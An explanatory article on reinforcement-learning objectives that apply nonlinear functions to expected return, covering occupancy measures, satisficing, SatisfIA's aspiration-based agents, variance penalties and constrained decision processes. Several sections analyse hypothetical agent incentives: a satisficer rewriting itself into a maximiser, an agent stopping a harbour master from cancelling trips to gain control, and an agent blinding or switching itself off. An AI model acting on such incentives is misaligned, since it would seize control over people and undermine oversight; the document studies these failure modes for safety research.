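# Nonlinear functions of expected return as objectives in reinforcement learning

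## Expected return, policy rankings and where a nonlinear function can be applied

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Most tasks involve chance, so the same behaviour can collect a lot of reward on one attempt and little on the next. The standard objective therefore ranks behaviours by the total reward they collect on average. Many researchers regard this objective as a general way to state goals, and the claim that it can state every goal is called the reward hypothesis.

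A smaller line of work computes the expected return as usual and then applies a nonlinear function to it, such as a cap, a threshold or, when there are several rewards, the minimum of their expected returns. Some of these objectives express preferences that no single reward can express, while others rank all policies exactly as the standard objective does. Telling them apart requires a few definitions and one fact about averages.

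### A fishing boat as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for every transition (a state, an action and the next state) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

In a small example, an agent controls a fishing boat that starts every run in harbour. Each morning the agent can fish inshore, fish offshore or wait. Fishing inshore always earns 5, while fishing offshore earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. Waiting earns nothing and leaves the boat in harbour, with the same choice the next morning. The season ends after one trip, with no further reward. The payoffs come from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which uses them as a case where one might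 reasonably prefer the certain 5 despite its lower average.

The reward in this example is a Markov reward, meaning a single number for each step that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A catch is worth the same regardless of how many mornings the boat has already spent in harbour.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy assigns the same probabilities to the actions whenever the agent is in a given state, and it is deterministic if it always picks one action per state. The boat has three deterministic stationary policies (always inshore, always offshore, always wait) and infinitely many stationary policies that randomise, such as sailing inshore with probability one half each morning and otherwise waiting.

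The return G is the discounted sum of rewards along one run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an inshore catch counts for 5 on the first morning, 4.5 after one morning of waiting, and 4.05 after two. The expected return J(π) is the average of G over the runs that policy π produces. Always fishing inshore has J = 5, always fishing offshore has J = ½ · 11 + ½ · 0 = 5.5, and always waiting has J = 0. For the boat that tosses a coin every morning, J = ½ · 5 + ½ · 0.9 · J, so J is about 4.55.

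The standard objective, here called linear expected reward, ranks policies by their expected return J under one Markov reward. This gives a policy ranking, which orders all policies from worst to best and allows ties. For the three deterministic policies, the order is offshore, inshore, wait.

### Occupancy measures and mixtures

The word "linear" refers to a way of rewriting J. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define the occupancy measure m(π) as a list with one entry for each transition:

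m(π)[s, a, s′] = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

Each entry is the expected number of times the policy makes that transition, with later occurrences discounted. The policy of always fishing inshore has an entry of 1 for the trip from harbour to a modest catch. Always fishing offshore gives 0.5 for the trip to a full hold and 0.5 for the trip to an empty one. Always waiting gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for the transition from harbour to harbour.

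To get J from this, take the definition of expected return and write out the expectation at each time step as a sum over transitions, probability times reward. Then add up over time first and over transitions second, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′) · R(s, a, s′) = Σ R(s, a, s′) · m(π)[s, a, s′] = R · m(π)

In their proofs, Skalse and Abate split J into two parts. The first maps the policy to a point in space, its occupancy measure, and can be complicated. The second is a weighted sum of that point's coordinates, with the rewards as fixed weights.

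A mixture of policies means choosing one of several policies at random before the run starts and then keeping to it. Suppose the agent follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. At every time step the probability of any transition is then λ times its probability under π₁ plus (1 − λ) times its probability under π₂. The occupancy measures average in the same proportion, and since J is linear in the occupancy measure, so do the expected returns:

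J(mixture) = λ · J(π₁) + (1 − λ) · J(π₂)

An even mixture of "always inshore" and "always wait" therefore has J = 2.5. This is well below the 4.55 of the boat that tosses a coin every morning, because that boat has a new chance to sail each day, whereas under the mixture the boat never leaves the harbour in half of all runs.

An agent following a mixture has to remember the result of the first toss, but this makes little difference to expected returns. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) defines occupancy measures for policies with memory too, provided they reset it at the start of each run. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) sets out the classical result that every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure. In each state, the counterpart chooses each action with probability equal to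 its share of the occupancy there. The even mixture of inshore fishing and waiting has an occupancy of 0.5 on sailing and 5 on waiting, so its counterpart sails inshore with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, each morning. Its expected return is also 2.5.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the achievable occupancy measures of a finite problem form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. A Markov reward defines a direction in that space and ranks policies by how far their occupancy measures lie along it. Policies that tie lie on the same flat slice, and all the slices are parallel. Nonlinear objectives are of interest because they can rank policies less rigidly.

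### The function outside the average or inside it

Let f be a nonlinear function of one or more numbers. An outer nonlinear objective applies f to the expected return, giving f(J(π)), or to several expected returns together, giving f(J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)). An inner nonlinear objective applies f to the return G of each run and then averages the results, giving E[f(G)]. Subramani and colleagues call the outer form with one reward Outer Nonlinear Markov Rewards. Researchers who work with several rewards call the outer form "scalarised expected returns" and the inner form "expected scalarised returns".

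If f is a straight line, the order of operations makes no difference. If it bends, the difference can be large. Take the square root, and compare always fishing inshore with always fishing offshore:

| Policy | Possible returns | J | Outer: √J | Inner: E[√G] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inshore | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Always offshore | 11 or 0, equal chance | 5.5 | 2.35 | 1.66 |

Offshore fishing ranks above inshore fishing when the root is outside the average but below it when the root is inside, because half of √11 is only 1.66. The inshore figure is the same in both columns because the inshore return never varies. For a function that flattens as it rises, like the square root, applying it inside the average can never give a higher value than applying it outside, and any gap between the two values comes from uncertainty about the return. This is why economists use such functions inside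 the average to model aversion to risk. With a single reward, the same function doesn't model risk aversion when applied outside the average.

Whether to apply the function to the expected return or to the return of each run depends on who bears the outcome. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos every day, and so has good reason to judge a policy by average power use and average delay, with a patient who will go through a treatment once and has no use for the average outcome of many treatments. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give an example with two rewards in which this choice reverses the ranking of two policies. One policy's expected return is 50% higher than the other's on both rewards, so it ranks first when the function is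 applied to expected returns. But every run of that policy scores zero when the function is applied to each run, so it then ranks second. (This can happen if each run yields only one of the two rewards and the function multiplies them.)

The two forms also differ in that an outer objective does not depend on how returns spread around their mean. The even mixture of inshore fishing and waiting has the same occupancy measure as the stationary policy that sails with probability one in eleven, so every outer objective built on expected returns with that discount factor gives them the same value. For the square root, this value is √2.5, or 1.58. The inner objective gives 1.12 for the mixture and 1.48 for the stationary policy. Half the runs of the mixture end with nothing, while the stationary policy eventually brings in a catch with probability 1, though often a heavily discounted one.

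The function can also be applied in a third place, to the reward of each step. Mertens and colleagues illustrate all three with workers who handle toxic substances. A single day's dose can do acute harm, which calls for a function on each step. The total over a month has its own effects, which call for a function on each run, and damage from exposure over years depends on the long-run average. They argue that one problem can involve all three at once and that existing methods handle only one at a time. A function of each step's Markov reward is another Markov reward, so a single reward can state the step-level objective, which remains linear expected reward. This objective also differs from the inner form. If the boat waits one morning and then fishes inshore, taking the root of the step's reward gives 0.9 · √5 = 2.01, while taking the root of the return gives √4.5 = 2.12.

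In general, changing the rewards cannot reproduce the inner form. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with a discount factor of at least 0.5 put all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. No Markov reward therefore has √G as its return. Their theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a given environment, and they acknowledge that its conclusion can fail in particular environments. If the boat could not wait, for example, a designer could assign √5 and √11 to its two successful trips by hand. But that requires detailed knowledge of the environment beforehand, and the result would not carry over to a different one.

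The inner form is also harder to use in practice, because many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a state's value into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes later. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that a nonlinear function does not distribute over that sum, so the equation fails. Whether a gamble is worth taking may then depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, so the usual remedy is to add that running total to the state.

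### What a function of one expected return can change

With a single reward and the function on the outside, everything depends on the shape of f over the values that J can actually take. Three shapes matter, and the boat shows all of them:

| Policy | J | √J | Step: 1 if J ≥ 5, otherwise 0 | Tent: J up to 5, then 10 − J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offshore | 5.5 | 2.35 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Always inshore | 5 | 2.24 | 1 | 5 |
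| Even mixture of inshore and waiting | 2.5 | 1.58 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strictly increasing f leaves the policy ranking as it was. By definition f(x) is greater than f(y) exactly when x is greater than y, so no pair of policies changes places and no ties appear or vanish. The best policy stays the same as well. What can change is the course of training. Many algorithms adjust a policy's parameters a little at a time in the direction that raises the objective fastest (the gradient), and by the chain rule the gradient of f(J) is f′(J) times the gradient of J. The direction is the same and the length differs, much as if someone had altered the step size along the way. (A strictly decreasing f turns the ranking upside down, and the reward −R does that too.)

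A step or a flat stretch in f creates ties between policies. Under the step function in the table, offshore and inshore fishing become equally good, and the mixture becomes as bad as never leaving port. As long as f never falls, the policy with the highest J remains among the best, so the ties may not matter to a designer who only wants one good policy. But an algorithm that follows the gradient has no direction to follow on a flat stretch, because f′ is zero there. Replacing the step with a smooth S-shaped curve provides a gradient, and Skalse and Abate describe such soft versions for objectives that count how many thresholds a policy meets. With only one reward and one threshold, however, the smooth curve is strictly increasing, so it ranks policies exactly as J does and removes the ties that were the reason for using a step.

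A non-monotone f, one that rises in some places and falls in others, reorders policies and can change which one is best. Under the tent function, for example, inshore fishing ranks above offshore fishing, although its expected return is lower.

No Markov reward with the same discount factor can reproduce the policy ranking produced by the step or the tent function. The expected return of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their expected returns, so under any Markov reward it changes at a constant rate as the weight on the second policy rises from 0 to 1. It therefore rises throughout, falls throughout or stays the same. The step function does not follow this pattern between "always wait" and "always inshore", because every mixture with a weight below 1 on inshore fishing has J below 5 and ties with waiting, and the value jumps only when the weight reaches 1. Nor does the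 tent function between "always wait" and "always offshore", where the value rises until the weight on offshore fishing reaches 10/11 and then falls.

The same argument applies to any single reward. A Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of f(J) if and only if f is strictly increasing, strictly decreasing or constant over the range of J. Squaring is not monotone over all numbers, but the boat's J is never negative, so J² ranks policies exactly as J does. No policy can reach a threshold of 6, so that threshold makes all policies tie, as does a reward of zero everywhere. With several rewards, there is no single J whose order an increasing function could preserve, so this condition does not apply.

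### Two tests for expressing a preference

Under the standard used so far, called the ranking test here, a reward expresses a preference only if it reproduces the full policy ranking. A weaker standard, the optimum test, requires only that the desired policy be optimal under the reward.

Under the weaker standard, a single reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal. Skalse and Abate's construction gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses in each state and −1 for every other action, so any deviation that occurs in practice lowers the return. For the boat, penalising offshore trips and waiting makes inshore fishing the only optimal policy, so the tent function passes the optimum test while failing the ranking test. The two objectives still disagree about other policies. A mixture of ten parts offshore fishing to one part waiting has J = 5 and ties for first place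 under the tent function, but the penalties put it below plain offshore fishing.

Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" on this reading. Whoever writes down the penalties must already know the right action in every state, which is what reinforcement learning is supposed to find out. The construction also cannot make a randomising policy the only optimum, because by their characterisation the optimal policies of a Markov reward are always those that pick, in each state, from some fixed set of equally good actions. If the tent's peak moves to 4, no deterministic stationary policy of the boat reaches it, but sailing inshore with probability two sevenths each morning does. A reward that makes this policy optimal has to make sailing inshore and waiting equally good, so waiting forever is optimal too.

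Pairs of policies raise a similar difficulty. In their research summary on DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both moves are optimal in every cell, a policy that goes back and forth between two cells is also optimal.

The main argument for the ranking test concerns training in practice. Skalse and Abate observe that finding the best policy is often impossible in complex environments, so a reward must correctly rank the imperfect policies that a learning algorithm might actually produce. Subramani and colleagues, who compare seventeen ways of specifying objectives, agree that a reward with the right ranking is more likely to give a useful training signal than one that only gets the best policy right. They add that the ranking is the finest-grained measure they know of. Dividing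 policies into acceptable and unacceptable discards the order within each class, so any difference this division reveals also appears in the ranking. The ranking test is also consistent with decision theory, which studies what preference orderings a utility function can represent.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate the point with a small grid world containing a goal and a fire. If the task is only "reach the goal as quickly as possible", it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays at its starting point forever, though most people who set such a task would prefer one to the other. For finite environments, they also give an efficient procedure that takes a set of acceptable policies or a partial ordering of the deterministic ones, and either returns a Markov reward that captures it or determines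 that none exists.

A weakness of the ranking test is that a single misplaced pair counts as failure, even if no sensible training run would ever produce either policy. The test also doesn't measure how much a designer would lose by using the nearest Markov reward instead. Skalse and Abate leave open whether one could bound the worst-case loss from approximating a multi-reward objective with a single reward.

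## Aiming for a set expected return instead of the highest

The tent function applied to the fishing boat favoured an expected return close to a chosen value and penalised anything above it. A smoother objective with the same peak is −(J − a)², where a is the target. Its maximum is 0, which a policy reaches when its expected return equals the target. Some AI safety researchers propose goals of this kind for agents that should do a job without overdoing it.

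The function's effect depends on the target. The boat's expected return can be anything from 0 to 5.5. With a target of 6, every policy falls short, so the objective rises with J and changes only the course of training, with steps that shrink as J approaches its maximum. With a target of 4, the full ranking of policies changes in a way that no Markov reward can reproduce. The best policies also change, and are now all those with J = 4. They include the randomising inshore policy from the tent example and the mixture that fishes offshore with probability 8/11 and otherwise waits forever. For policies above the target, the gradient reverses and training lowers the expected return.

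### Satisficing and Armstrong's objection

The idea grew out of satisficing, a term Herbert Simon introduced into economics in 1956. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) explains that Simon's agent searches through alternatives until it finds one whose return exceeds an aspiration level. In this original sense, the aspiration level determines when the search stops. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) still uses it that way, building on an algorithm that explores actions until one exceeds the aspiration level and then keeps choosing that action.

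A satisficing objective for whole policies requires J to be at least a, which makes the objective a step function of J. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this offers little protection. In his example, an agent with a target of 9 paperclips meets it once it is 90% sure of having built ten. Because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, having one at work gives an expected utility at least as high as having a satisficer. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program can therefore easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser, which may well be simpler than working out a plan of its own. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

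The argument shows that a satisficer may maximise, which is unsurprising because the policy with the highest J is always among the optimal policies under a step function. Whether the agent chooses that policy depends on how it breaks ties, which the requirement "J at least a" doesn't specify. Several commenters on Armstrong's post raised this point, and he agreed that the agent is indifferent between options above the threshold. But he added that becoming a maximiser meets the target in a single move, while remaining a satisficer might not meet it at all.

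One commenter described a case where a satisficer that decides one move at a time can reach its target only by rewriting itself. The satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it is offered 9, which it can refuse in order to receive 10. It will accept the 9 because they meet its target, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so it can expect 9. Others replied that an agent that chooses a complete policy before the toss can commit to refusing the 9 without rewriting itself. If several policies reach the target, the agent's tie-breaking rule still applies.

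Another reply is to move the function inside the average. If X is the number of paperclips, an agent that caps the average, min(E[X], 9), is content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the average is 10. An agent that caps each outcome first, E[min(X, 9)], gives that gamble almost no value and builds nine paperclips instead. Armstrong mentions a drawback of capping each outcome, which is that the agent might obsessively recount its paperclips because each recount makes it slightly more certain of how many it has.

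A different commenter proposed giving the agent a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A maximiser would overshoot this band, so the agent has a reason not to become one. Armstrong answered that this is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. That isn't quite right, because a bounded utility function assigns a value to each outcome before averaging, while the band applies to the average itself. For example, a 50% chance of 0 paperclips and a 50% chance of 20 gives an expected 10, which scores 1, although a certain 0 and a certain 20 both score 0. Under expected utility, a mixture can never rank above both of its components.

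*Aspiration-based Q-learning*, which came out of an internship supervised by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, uses a single target instead of a band. It compares three agents that harvest apples. The maximiser harvests as many as possible, and the satisficer harvests at least *a* apples. The "aspiring" agent aims to harvest *a* apples on average, so it fails if it maximises, unless *a* is the maximum.

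### The safety argument

Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a volunteer project on such agents. Its *Informal introduction* (2024) argues that it may be impossible to write down an objective function that a very capable agent could safely maximise. People have long failed to agree on values, and there may be no universal moral truths. Even if a good function existed, it might be too complicated to compute, or nobody might be able to verify that the agent follows it. Designers would then have to use an imperfect proxy, and maximising a proxy tends to lead to extreme actions where the proxy and the real aim differ (known as Goodhart's law).

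The project's researchers therefore assume that an advanced agent should be given an "aspiration", a constraint such as "buy 21 apples on average", and should not maximise any function of the state or history of the world. More of the constrained quantity need not be better, and their examples include the global mean temperature and a client's body weight. They also assume that programmers must write the decision algorithm by hand, so that its properties are known in advance and ideally provable. This rules out systems in which one large neural network does everything. The researchers present these assumptions as working hypotheses and say that opinions within their team vary widely.

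Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, add that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be an unusually harmful one. This may give less protection when the target is hard to reach. There are many harmless ways to buy a few apples, but there may be few or no harmless ways to reach a more difficult target.

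A recent alternative keeps the linear objective of maximising expected reward but changes the agent's beliefs. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, consider an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes that could plausibly lead to that loss, and it hands control to a safe mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor goes to zero over time. They also prove that if an event has a sufficiently simple description, the agent's own policy will not bring it about before a mentor has done so. The agent's caution comes from how it estimates J, whereas in SatisfIA's designs caution has to come from the goal and the choice among ways of reaching it.

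### How the algorithm splits a target across steps

Hitting a target expected return is easy if any policy that does so is acceptable. SatisfIA's *Formal framework, basic algorithm* proves that some policy has J = a if and only if the target a lies between the lowest and highest achievable expected returns. The agent can toss a suitably biased coin before the run, then follow either the maximising or the minimising policy throughout. In the boat example with a target of 4, the agent fishes offshore with probability 8/11 and waits forever with probability 3/11.

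The researchers call this method catastrophic for safety. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by mean temperature, might randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The example also shows that the equality J = a only partly answers Armstrong. It rules out the maximising policy, but not one that turns into a maximiser with just the right probability. SatisfIA acknowledges that the agent might also cause other agents to maximise, but considers a rule against that beyond the project's scope.

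Another simple method is to subtract each reward from the target as it arrives. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* shows how this can fail. Suppose the target is 10 with no discounting, and half of all runs begin with a reward of 15 that the agent can't give back. Those runs end at 15, while in the other half the agent still aims for 10 and gets it, so the average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have to aim for 5 in the runs without the early reward, to offset the 15 it might have received.

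SatisfIA's algorithm aims for a set expected return by planning ahead with a model of the environment. In the project's example, an agent at home can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy 3 or 6 apples, and its target is 2.5 apples on average.

1. Working backwards from the end, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected number of apples it can still obtain in each state and after each action. These "feasibility intervals" are 3 to 6 for the market, 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for the bus and exactly 0 for staying at home.
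2. It gives each available action its own target, by moving the current target to the nearest value inside that action's interval. Walking gets 3, the bus gets 2.5 and staying at home gets 0.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower. The choice is otherwise free. Suppose it picks staying at home and walking.
4. It randomises between the two so that their targets average out to the current target. Here it walks with probability 5/6, since 5/6 · 3 = 2.5.
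5. It carries out the action and observes the next state. The new target sits at the same relative position in the new state's interval as the action's target did in the action's interval. After walking, the target of 3 is at the bottom of the range from 3 to 6, so the agent buys 3 apples.

If the agent had picked staying at home and the bus in step 3, it would have taken the bus for certain, because the bus's target equals 2.5. That target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the bus arrives in time, the target at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. The agent meets it by buying 3 apples with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the new target is 0. The average is again 2/3 · 3.75 = 2.5.

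The algorithm hits a feasible target exactly, provided that the model predicts transitions correctly and the environment is finite with no loops. The proof works backwards from the final states. Step 4 ensures that the action targets average out to the state's target. Step 5 preserves an action's target because a position a fraction λ of the way along an interval is a linear function of the interval's two ends:

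Σ P(s′) · [r + low(s′) + λ · (high(s′) − low(s′))] = low(action) + λ · (high(action) − low(action))

The sum is over the possible next states s′, r is the expected change during the transition to s′, and the right-hand side is the action's target. The agent does not need to subtract the reward it has already received, because the intervals account for it.

Step 2 moves the target only when it lies outside the interval, because rescaling it would add needless randomness. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one. With rescaling, it would toss a coin on both days and end up with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Without rescaling, it gets exactly one apple. However, an agent whose target lands on the end of an interval acts as a maximiser or minimiser from then on, like the agent that walked to the market and bought as little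 as it could. A suggested remedy is to compute the intervals from two more moderate policies.

### Several targets and experiments with learning

Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once. The goal becomes a convex set that must contain the expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The feasibility intervals become many-sided regions, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside each one, a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three. The corners of this shape are the expected totals of a few reference policies. The guarantee still holds if the goal overlaps the shape at the start. For a fixed number of quantities, the computation grows linearly with the number of possible transitions.

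The free choice in step 3 leaves room for safety criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. They also define "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. An agent that avoids states with high disordering potential would stay out of positions of great influence. They suggest using these measures to weight a random choice rather than minimising any of them outright, because minimising would bring back the extreme optimisation they want to avoid.

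The paper's numerical experiments test how quickly reference policies can be found, and don't measure whether the agents are safer. In randomly generated environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

Learning to hit a target return without a model of the environment has proved harder. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* tested several methods, starting with one that always aims a fixed fraction λ of the way between the expected returns of the worst and best available actions. When actions affect only the immediate reward, the expected return rises linearly with λ. But in one small environment where actions also affect the next state, the expected return was 20λ², so λ = 0.5 produced only a quarter of the maximum. A designer therefore can't choose λ directly from the desired return.

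The next step of the internship was to learn the rescaling method with neural networks. Preliminary results were promising for repeated choices among fixed options with noisy payoffs, but fell short in more complex settings. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, only needs to give the best action the highest estimate, but an agent aiming for a target needs accurate estimates. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent took maximising actions at the start of each run and overshot. It later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end. Subtracting rewards from the target did better in these tests despite its theoretical flaw, because an agent that overshoots can often stop collecting reward. With a million training steps instead of 100,000, one version of the rescaling method matched subtraction in two of the three test environments. These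 difficulties with learning were among the reasons SatisfIA moved to planning with a known model.

### Equal averages with very different outcomes

Hitting the target on average says nothing about individual runs. With a target of 4, a certain return of 4, a 40% chance of 10 and a 0.4% chance of 1,000 all have J = 4, so the outer objective ranks them equally. The inner version, −E[(G − a)²], measures the distance from the target in each run before averaging:

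| Outcome | J | Var(G) | Outer: −(J − 4)² | Inner: −E[(G − 4)²] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 4 | 24 | 0 | −24 |
| 0.4% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 4 | 3,984 | 0 | −3,984 |
| 3 for certain | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

To see where the difference comes from, split the distance from the target into two parts, G − a = (G − J) + (J − a), and square it:

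(G − a)² = (G − J)² + 2(G − J)(J − a) + (J − a)²

Now take the average over runs. The first term becomes the variance of G. The middle term vanishes, because J − a is a constant and G − J averages to zero by the definition of J. The last term is already a constant. This leaves

E[(G − a)²] = Var(G) + (J − a)²

The inner objective is therefore the outer objective with a penalty for variance, and it favours policies that make the outcome certain. If the boat waits two mornings and then fishes inshore, its return is always 4.05. The inner loss is 0.05², or 0.0025, and no other policy has a lower one. The outer objective ranks this policy below the mixture of 8/11 offshore fishing and 3/11 waiting, which has J = 4 exactly but a variance of 28. The outer objective is of little use to a designer who wants a return of about 4 on each occasion. It may suit a household that shops every week and stores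 its apples, because the deviations largely cancel out over many weeks.

### What each version implies for seeking control

The variance term gives an agent an incentive to remove sources of uncertainty from its surroundings, and these may include people. Suppose the boat makes a single trip worth 5, but a harbour master cancels one trip in five at random. The expected return is then 4, which is the target, and the inner loss is 0.8 · 1² + 0.2 · 4² = 4. If the agent stopped the harbour master from cancelling trips, the return would be 5 for certain. This would lower the inner loss to 1 but raise the outer loss from 0 to 1, so only the inner objective gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

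This restraint depends on the agent being able to reach the target without interfering. If the harbour master cancelled half of all trips, the expected return would be 2.5 and the outer loss would be 1.5², or 2.25. Interfering would again reduce the loss to 1, so the agent would do better by interfering under either version. An outer objective with an ambitious target can give an agent the same reason to gain power as an ordinary reward would.

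The restraint is also weaker than it may seem. If the agent could both stop the cancellations and throw back a fifth of its catch, it would get 4 for certain. Under the outer objective, this ties with doing nothing, so the agent has no incentive either to take control or to refrain. The choice then depends on the tie-breaking rule, which is why criteria such as the disordering potential matter so much in these designs.

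The agent's behavior also depends on when it evaluates J. An agent that has to meet its target only once has no reason to keep checking. In the comments on his post, Armstrong considers a satisficer that must also never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. He predicts that this agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expectation can't fall if it receives no new information.

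### Adding a limit on variance

A designer who wants a compromise between the two versions, with some protection against extreme outcomes but less incentive for the agent to control everything, can weight the variance and use the objective −(J − a)² − c · Var(G). Setting c = 0 gives the outer version and c = 1 the inner one. With c = 0.1, the three gambles from the table score 0, −2.4 and −398.4. In the example with one cancelled trip in five, the agent's loss is then 0.4 if it leaves the harbour master alone and 1 if it stops him, so it leaves him alone. Interfering scores better only when c exceeds 0.25. But if the agent could also throw back part of the catch, any positive c would favour taking control.

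The variance is itself a function of two expectations, Var(G) = E[G²] − J². As with other inner objectives, expressing E[G²] through a reward for each step generally means adding the running total w to the state. In a run without discounting, a reward r raises the squared total from w² to (w + r)², so the reward for that step is 2wr + r². The objective then becomes an outer nonlinear function of two expected returns:

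−(J − a)² − c · Var(G) = −[(1 − c)J² − 2aJ + a² + c · E[G²]]

When the weight c is 1, the J² term disappears and the inner objective is linear in the two expected returns, so it is ordinary expected reward on the enlarged set of states. At any other weight, the objective is still nonlinear.

Finance has used objectives of this kind since 1952, when Harry Markowitz proposed choosing portfolios with a high average return and a low variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, study the same trade-off for agents that act over several steps, and find that it can produce odd behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and can then take a further 1 or refuse it. To get a variance of zero, it must take the second reward if it first received 0 and refuse it if it first received 1, so that the total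 is always 1. More generally, an agent that has done unexpectedly well early on may seek losses to keep the variance down.

Randomising can also help. Suppose one action pays 0 for certain, another has a mean and a variance of 1, and the variance must not exceed one half. A deterministic agent has to choose the first action and earns nothing, but one that chooses the second with probability 0.29 stays within the limit and earns 0.29 on average. (Whether it can be rational to prefer a lottery to each of its prizes is a separate question.)

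The main difficulty is computational. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether any policy meets given limits on mean and variance is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case efficiently. Their proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is known to be hard. With probability one half, the run ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number on the list and chooses whether to add or subtract it. The variance is zero only if the total is always 0, so an agent that achieves zero variance has found an equal split.

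Despite this result, the problem is practical to solve when rewards are small whole numbers. If all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and a run lasts T steps, the running total can take at most 2KT + 1 values. For K = 100 and T = 10, adding this total to the state multiplies the number of states by at most 2,001. Linear programming can then determine whether some policy has an expected return of exactly a and a variance no greater than v, in time that grows polynomially with K. Large rewards make the method impractical, since K grows tenfold with each additional digit. For the more usual problem of maximising the mean within a variance limit, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give only approximate algorithms, because the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set, unlike the pairs of J and E[G²].

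Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the problem as lacking an efficient method for runs of fixed length, and proposes an algorithm. Dima and colleagues avoid the full optimisation and suggest using a policy's variance as an extra criterion when choosing actions, since computing it for a given policy takes only a recursion similar to the Bellman equation. The agent still hits its target on average and tends towards less variable outcomes, but the variance isn't guaranteed to be as low as possible.

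## Capping expected harm while maximising expected reward

Variance is only one of the things a designer might want to limit. A more common restriction is a cap on the average of a second quantity, such as fuel use, pollution or harm to people. Researchers model this as a constrained Markov decision process, which attaches a cost as well as a reward to every transition. Let J₁ be the expected return computed from the rewards and J₂ the expected return computed from the costs. The agent's task is then to

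maximise J₁(π) subject to J₂(π) ≤ c

where c is the cap. A problem can have several costs, each with its own cap.

This is an outer nonlinear objective in two expected returns, since the task amounts to maximising

f(J₁, J₂) = J₁ if J₂ ≤ c, and −∞ otherwise

Here all policies that exceed the cap tie for last place. Skalse and Abate use a version that also ranks these policies, from least to most expected harm. As long as some policy meets the cap, both versions have the same best policies.

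### Two actions and a cap of 1

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions. Action A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, action B has a reward of 2 and no cost, and the expected cost must not exceed 1. If the agent takes A with probability p, then

J₁ = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

J₂ = 4p

The cap limits p to at most 0.25. Since J₁ rises with p, the best policy takes A with probability 0.25 and earns 4 on average. An agent that can't randomise has to take B and earns only 2.

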